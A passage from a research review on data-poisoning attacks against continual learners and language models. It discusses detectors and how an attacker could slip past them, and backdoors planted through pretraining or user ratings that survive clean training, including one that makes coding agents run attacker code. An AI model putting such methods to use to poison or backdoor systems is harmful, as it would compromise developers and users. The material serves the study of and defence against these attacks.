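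In the experiments, the developer discards both tasks when the score exceeds 2.5 times its average over the previous five scores.

The running average also suggests a way around the detector. If the attacker shifts five tasks in a row by the same amount, only the first and last create a difference between neighbouring tasks. Hu and Duan's algorithm, as written, would discard those two and accept the three in between, however large the shift. Their proof covers how one poisoned task affects the next score, but not an attacker who poisons the next task to match.

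The theorem also requires strong assumptions. It assumes that the problem is linear regression, that all tasks share the same correct weights, and that the attacker alters only labels. A fixed share of the tasks must also carry information about every direction in which the weights can vary. In split MNIST, by contrast, only one task has images of a given digit, so later tasks cannot correct what the model learned about it.

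The guarantee is also weak for short streams. In the running average, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the developer accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm, the theorem's threshold for T tasks is √(40T). That is about 63 at 100 tasks, so shifts of 5 would pass unnoticed. With ten poisoned tasks, the bound on the squared error from the attack is 2,000/T, which is 20 at 100 tasks and 0.2 at 10,000. Hu and Duan derive a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

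### The experiments with ten poisoned tasks

Hu and Duan test the detector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They randomly divide each dataset's 50,000 training images into 100 tasks of 500 and poison ten tasks chosen at random. Each task is therefore a random sample of one dataset, unlike the tasks in the split benchmarks that most other papers use.

For CIFAR-100, a frozen pretrained model turns each image into 768 numbers, and the learner trains only a final linear layer. The attacker adds 10 to each number, so it must alter data inside the system rather than the images. For CIFAR-10, the learner trains a small network from scratch.

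The detector flagged every attack and kept accuracy on CIFAR-100 close to its level without an attack. The attack had only a mild effect on that accuracy anyway, which Hu and Duan attribute to the frozen model's existing knowledge. They take this as a reason to monitor weight updates, since a developer watching accuracy could miss the attack.

Discarding two tasks for each alarm removes about 20 of the 100 tasks if the poisoned ones are not adjacent. That loss is acceptable when all the tasks cover the same classes. On split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks, a single alarm would remove four of the ten classes.

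Pawlak and colleagues object that most standard defences assume only a small share of the data is poisoned, which does not hold inside a fully poisoned task. Task-to-task verification avoids that problem by comparing whole tasks, but it still relies on most tasks in the stream being clean.

### When any task may be poisoned

If nearly every task is poisoned, a developer who discards suspicious tasks has nothing left to learn from. For bounded attacks without a shift, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty to make the model less sensitive to the attacker's noise. In their linear problem, the effect of noise along one direction in the weights is proportional to

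γ / (n(λ + γ)²)

Here γ measures how much the task's data varies along that direction, λ is the strength of the penalty, and n is the number of examples. The attacker does the most damage by putting all its noise into the most sensitive direction. The defender strengthens the penalty there until several directions are equally sensitive, which leaves no single best direction to attack.

This slows learning in the protected directions. If γ and n are both 1, raising λ from 1 to 3 cuts the sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.0625, but also cuts the new task's influence on the weights from a half to a quarter.

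The error falls in proportion to 1/T with either this penalty or the EWC penalty. Hu and Duan prove that their penalty does better only in a special case, where the same directions stay vulnerable and their shares of the error stabilize. In a simulation with eight weights and ten tasks, their method had a lower error than EWC. It also reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the attacker could poison every task.

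A version of iCaRL, which uses exemplar replay, beat EWC when the attacker poisoned ten tasks but did worse than EWC when the attacker could poison all of them. Hu and Duan attribute the first result to clean stored examples, which help the model recover after a rare attack, and the second to the lack of a penalty, which leaves the model exposed to constant noise. The stored examples may also contribute to the second result, since they would come from poisoned tasks too. The experiments did not include replay combined with an EWC penalty.

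The two settings differ in more than the number of poisoned tasks. In the frequent attack on CIFAR-100, the squared changes to a task's features sum to at most 2,000. In the rare attack they sum to 38.4 million, so each change is about 140 times as large on average. The frequent attacker also aims its noise at the most sensitive features, whereas the rare attacker adds the same constant everywhere. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

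### Acting without seeing the future

Hu and Duan's guarantee for the detector depends on the attacker not knowing the next task's features when it poisons the current one. The attacker must therefore keep the poison small enough to go undetected whatever the next task is. An attacker who knew the next task might be able to make a larger change without it showing in the next score.

The closest evidence on the value of knowing what comes next is from online learning, in which a model updates after each new example or small batch. Most of this work assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning each is a separate random draw from one unchanging source.

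In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) assume the attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order. The attacker can change a limited number of examples in a stream of 400, and the victim is a binary linear classifier. The best positions in the stream to attack depend on the attacker's goal and on how quickly the learner reduces its step size.

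| Learner's step size | To damage the final model | To damage the model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or slowly shrinking | End of the stream | Start, or spread throughout |
| Quickly shrinking | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

If the training steps shrink quickly, the first few examples largely determine the model. Otherwise, the last examples have the most influence, so an attacker who wants to damage the final model benefits from knowing when the stream will end. The attacker has this advantage in the experiments on BrainWash and on the attack by Han and colleagues, because the attacker poisons the last task and the model is tested straight afterwards.

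Wang and Chaudhuri's best attack beat both label flipping and an attacker who ignored the order of the data and placed poison at random positions. This shows that order matters, but not how much seeing future data helps, because an attacker could know how the learner's step size changes without knowing any later examples.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) makes a more direct comparison. Its attacker sees the model and each example as it arrives, and knows how the learner updates. The attacker uses past examples to simulate possible future ones, plans a series of changes, makes only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives.

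In one test, the learner estimates the centres of two groups of numbers, around −1 and +1, while the attacker tries to push the estimates to −3 and +3. The attacker aims to minimise a score that combines the learner's distance from those false centres with the size of the changes to the data.

| Attacker | Total cost over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Considers only the current step | 3,372 |
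| Plans ahead using simulated data | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

Planning with simulated data gave the attacker more than 99% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the future. The short-sighted attacker achieved 11%, because it made only small changes at each step and never moved the model far. Attackers that planned ahead made large changes early, then needed only small ones to hold the model in place.

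Zhang and colleagues also ran ten tests on real data, giving the attacker 1,000 examples from before the attack. Planning did as well as full knowledge in all seven tests where the attacker looked 80 steps ahead. It did worse in the other three, where limited computing time allowed only 20 steps.

Their theory is much weaker evidence than their experiments that an attacker can do without knowledge of the future. They prove that the disadvantage of not knowing the source of the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples the attacker has seen. But with 1,000 possible examples and the experiments' weighting of future costs, the bound isn't useful until the attacker has seen about 14 million examples.

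These results also show a limit of Hu and Duan's theory. Their attacker tries to do the most damage after the current task, like the short-sighted attacker here. An attacker who planned several tasks ahead could be more dangerous to their penalty-based defence, which they derive one task at a time.

Some attackers don't need to predict the data. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) considers an attacker who alters sensor readings that engineers will use to design a control system. The attacker calculates a series of transformations in advance and applies them to previously unseen readings, but must know the true model of the physical system.

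### Preparing the model for one particular batch

Knowing future data helps an attacker more when the attack depends on a specific piece of it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that prepares a model so that one later batch suddenly lowers its accuracy. The attacker makes small changes to many earlier batches, trying to keep accuracy steady while setting up the model so that the update from the chosen batch will push its weights in a harmful direction. The attacker needs the model's weights at each step and must know the chosen batch in advance.

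On CIFAR-10, poisoning one batch with ε = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points without preparation and by 11.0 points with it. After preparation, even a clean batch lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy by 12.0 points, but it also changed the learner's momentum, a training setting that an attacker with only data access could not control.

The paper's most striking result, a fall from 82% to 28% in one step, comes from federated learning, where many devices send model updates to a central server. The attacker alters these updates, which gives them much more power than altering images would.

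An attacker with write access to later data can also know a future batch without predicting it, because the attacker will supply that batch.

### Limiting the damage from an attacker who adapts

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the damage from an attacker who watches the model and adapts to it. The attacker can use the model's whole history, but each new example has only a fixed chance of being poisoned, and the poison must stay within a set range. The developer can use these limits to choose a learning rate and penalty that balance ordinary accuracy against the worst case.

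This limit does not shrink to zero as the stream grows, for the same reason that poisoning a tenth of all tasks keeps the running average off by 0.5. Bose and colleagues tested simple two-class image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and every attack they tried did less damage than the calculated limit. So far the method gives practical limits only for simple problems such as estimating an average or training a linear classifier.

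### Why a sequence of tasks is different

In an independent, identically distributed stream, past examples resemble future ones, which is why Zhang and colleagues' attacker lost so little by not seeing future examples. But a continual learner's next task may contain classes that have never appeared before. On split MNIST, an attacker who has seen only the digits zero to seven cannot use them to simulate a task of eights and nines.

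Knowing future tasks should therefore help an attacker more in continual learning than these results suggest, at least when the attacker poisons early and wants the damage to appear later. Kang and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the later tasks and relies on a general weakness of replay instead of predicting them. Some of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks avoid this problem by assuming access to the future task. No published experiment appears to compare the same attack on a continual learner with and without the next task's data, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

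Differences between tasks also hurt the defender. In an unchanging stream, later examples keep providing evidence about what the poison distorted, and Hu and Duan's convergence results depend on this. But if each task has its own classes, a poisoned task may be the model's only source of information about its classes, in which case a longer stream doesn't correct the damage.

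## Which of these kinds of access could a real attacker have?

A real attacker could get access by, for example, contracting to supply data, posting on a website that accepts comments or working for the developer. Much of the recent evidence on this comes from language models. Developers first pretrain these models on huge amounts of web text, then use smaller sets of examples and human ratings in post-training to turn them into assistants.

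### Adding to the training data

Write access to new data is the easiest kind to get, because developers collect so much of it from the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an attempt to post a comment on a web page would put poison in a model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they planted, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is

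0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one attempt in 750. The estimate comes from a simulation with one set of filters, and spam controls on real sites could lower it. Text in automated advertisements did not work at all, because it never appeared in the extracted text. Attackers can also take over web addresses that a public dataset lists. Liu and Ditzler cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that poisoning a web-scale dataset could cost less than $60.

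An outsider who posts text online cannot control what share of the training data that text makes up. For backdoors, the share may not matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. At the odds that Graf and colleagues estimate, getting 250 documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. STP, by contrast, needs at least 90% of the images in each class, far more than someone posting comments could control.

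Data suppliers have more control over what the developer receives. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers know less about how feasible this is. When they poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

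A supplier may also persuade developers to adopt a poisoned dataset. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines this route. In one experiment, the attacker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs (two answers with the better one marked). The attack had limited success, apparently because a model can learn to rank the attacker's answer higher without learning to produce it.

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have a weaker form of write access, since they choose the prompt and the rating but the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got the model to write false statements by asking it to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then upvoted the false one. In one test, the false statement described an invented animal called a wag. After tuning on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model chose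 the false claim in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones raised the rate of false choices from 34% to 73%.

These attacks were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the attacker's answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's programs after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows is easier than teaching it a new falsehood.

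### Whether the poison survives later training

The main experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hillel and colleagues each used a single training run, so they don't show how the poison's effect would change if the developer kept updating the model. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a partly trained model, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread across the training batches.

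Two other studies poisoned only the pretraining data and kept all later stages clean, which is closer to a sequence of tasks. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival, and followed pretraining with one stage of clean instruction tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used three clean stages. Their backdoor makes an AI agent download and run the attacker's code when a file path contains the word "anthropic". Their attacker knows nothing about the model or its later training. In both studies, poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text.

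| Attack | Model size (parameters) | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| False preference, Graf and colleagues | 65 million | 7.4 points, down from 18.6 |
| False preference, Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 2.6 points, down from 19.0 |
| Backdoor, Hu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | Works on 13.1% of prompts |
| Backdoor, Hu and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Works on 51.9% of prompts |
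| Backdoor, Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Works on 92.7% of prompts |

Larger models lost more of the false preference but kept more of the backdoor, possibly because ordinary chat examples can override a general preference, while a backdoor stays inactive during clean training, leaving little to correct. The studies also measure success differently. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the backdoor works at least once in 32 attempts, so 92.7% could mean a success rate as low as 8% per attempt. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's figure was only 10.5%.

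At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attacker also needs 100 million poisoned tokens (word fragments), about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contain. Some attacks on the largest model still succeeded at a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

### Reading data from earlier tasks

Deleting old data does not stop an attacker from reading it if the data was public. Graf and colleagues point out that some open-model developers publish their exact data sources and filtering tools. An attacker could run those filters on a poisoned text before posting it, although nobody has measured how much this would help.

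The continual learning experiments use public benchmarks such as MNIST for the old tasks, and anyone can download these. PACOL's gray-box and black-box versions need only images of the same kind as the old ones. A real attacker could easily find such images for some subjects, such as house numbers, but private data, such as photographs of the inside of a particular home or one hospital's patient records, would be harder to get. The attacker most likely to have private old data is its supplier, who may keep a copy after the developer has deleted its own.

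### Seeing the weights

Many developers start from a published model, called a pretrained backbone, and train it further on their own data. An attacker can download the same backbone, but that copy goes out of date once training changes the developer's weights. BrainWash and white-box PACOL need up-to-date weights, and the copy usually gives an attacker only partial knowledge of them. The attacker knows much more if the developer freezes the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged. In Hu and Duan's CIFAR-100 test, for example, only the final layer changes, so an attacker who recognized the backbone would know the rest of the network exactly.

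Current weights are harder to get, but some systems distribute them. Liu and Ditzler point out that participants in federated learning receive the shared model. A malicious participant would therefore have the weights as well as write access to its own part of the training data.

An attacker could also be an employee. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider insiders at AI companies moderately likely to tamper with a model, with the threat of prosecution as a partial deterrent. Even an insider who can change the weights directly may have reason to use poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude changes to the weights are easy to detect, because developers save copies of the model throughout training and record each copy's error. They are more worried about an insider who replaces the model with one poisoned elsewhere.

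The attacker may also be the person who publishes the weights. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who plants a backdoor before release and has no access afterwards. Like BadGCL, the paper's P-Trojan attack uses a trigger whose gradient resembles that of the clean task, so later clean training tends to reinforce the backdoor. In one test, fine-tuning on clean sentiment-analysis data reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%.

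This experiment does involve successive updates, since users fine-tune the model first on the targeted task and then on unrelated ones. Cui and colleagues report that methods meant to prevent forgetting help preserve the backdoor, as EWC did in Zhong and colleagues' experiments on digits. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could also lead coding agents to run malicious code.

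### Controlling a whole update

In ordinary training, one supplier's data is usually a small part of the total. Pawlak and colleagues argue that in continual learning, a single update can be small enough for one supplier to poison most of it. For example, a shop that trains its image classifier to recognize a new range of products might get all the photographs from the manufacturer.

Control of a whole task is less plausible in the pretraining of large language models, where the data comes from a vast number of sources. Post-training sets are smaller, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet them less carefully than web data. They think most attacks at this stage require insider access because most of the data is private, but they make an exception for attacks through user ratings.

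The Latent Task Backdoor requires control of the training process as well as the data, which is even harder for an outside supplier to get. A publisher of pretrained models has that control until it releases the model. A contributor to a code library that the developer uses could carry out the Blind Task Backdoor.

### Realistic and worst-case attackers

Pawlak and colleagues call earlier threat models unrealistic because they give the attacker data from several tasks, the trained model, or both. This criticism is fair for the attacker they consider, one malicious supplier among several, because few such suppliers could carry out BrainWash or the attack by Han and colleagues.

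The criticism does not apply to all continual learning. A regular data supplier may contribute to many updates, and Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that one provider's data could be split across several tasks, though they study a simpler case first. People who rate a chatbot's answers can also submit ratings before every update. Access to several tasks may therefore be more common than control of one whole task, although each contributor would usually affect only a small part of each update.

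It is still useful to study attackers who are unlikely to exist, because security researchers generally hold that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. The best-known version of this rule is Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Hu and Duan's guarantees assume a well-informed attacker, so they also hold against one who knows less.

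Both arguments are sound, but they address different questions. A successful attack by an ordinary supplier is evidence of a practical risk, while a successful BrainWash attack shows that a weakness exists but not how many people could exploit it. The stronger attacker is more useful for testing a defence. For instance, an attacker who knew how Pawlak and colleagues' detector worked might choose changes that kept the measured angle below the threshold.

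Even so, an attacker who knows the weights is not necessarily the most damaging one. Plain label flipping, which needs no access to the model, usually did more damage than PACOL. A defence that withstands BrainWash's small pixel changes could still fail against mislabelled old images. Testing for the worst case therefore means giving the attacker broad write access as well as the weights.

### Attacks on deployed systems

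Spam filters offer some of the clearest examples of attackers trying to poison a system that its developer keeps updating. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. The spammers were flipping labels through user feedback to attack the filter's current task. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users led it to post offensive messages. Some of those messages repeated what users had told it to say, so the incident is weak evidence of poisoned training.

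In a more recent case, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 language model. The text later allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards. Outsiders have no unpoisoned copy of R1 for comparison, so the cause is harder to establish than in an experiment.

Groups of people are now trying to poison AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, with 46,000 followers, and reports that such groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This does not show that the poison reached a training set, because a search summary can repeat a false web page even if the model was never trained on it.

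None of these cases matches the attacks on continual learners, in which poisoned data in one task harms performance on another. Such an attack could also go unnoticed if the developer had deleted the old data.

### From small image classifiers to larger systems

Backdoors can survive later clean training, especially when the attacker designs them to fit the clean task. This finding generalizes best, holding for digit classifiers, graph models and language models with billions of parameters, although how well the backdoors survive varies widely.

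The poison rates used against small classifiers do not carry over to language models. A typical rate of 1% would mean 2.6 billion poisoned tokens for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, whereas they used about 420,000. Their result is for backdoors, however, and does not show how much poison it would take to erase something a language model has already learned.

None of these language-model studies tried to cause that kind of forgetting. Hu et al. and Hillel et al. checked that the model's general abilities stayed intact, because a visible decline would give the attack away. Training text also overlaps far more between stages than split image benchmarks do between tasks, so later stages may restore some of what the poison removed. Attacks such as BrainWash and PACOL could therefore be weaker against a large language model than against a small classifier, but no study has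 directly tested either attack on a large language model.
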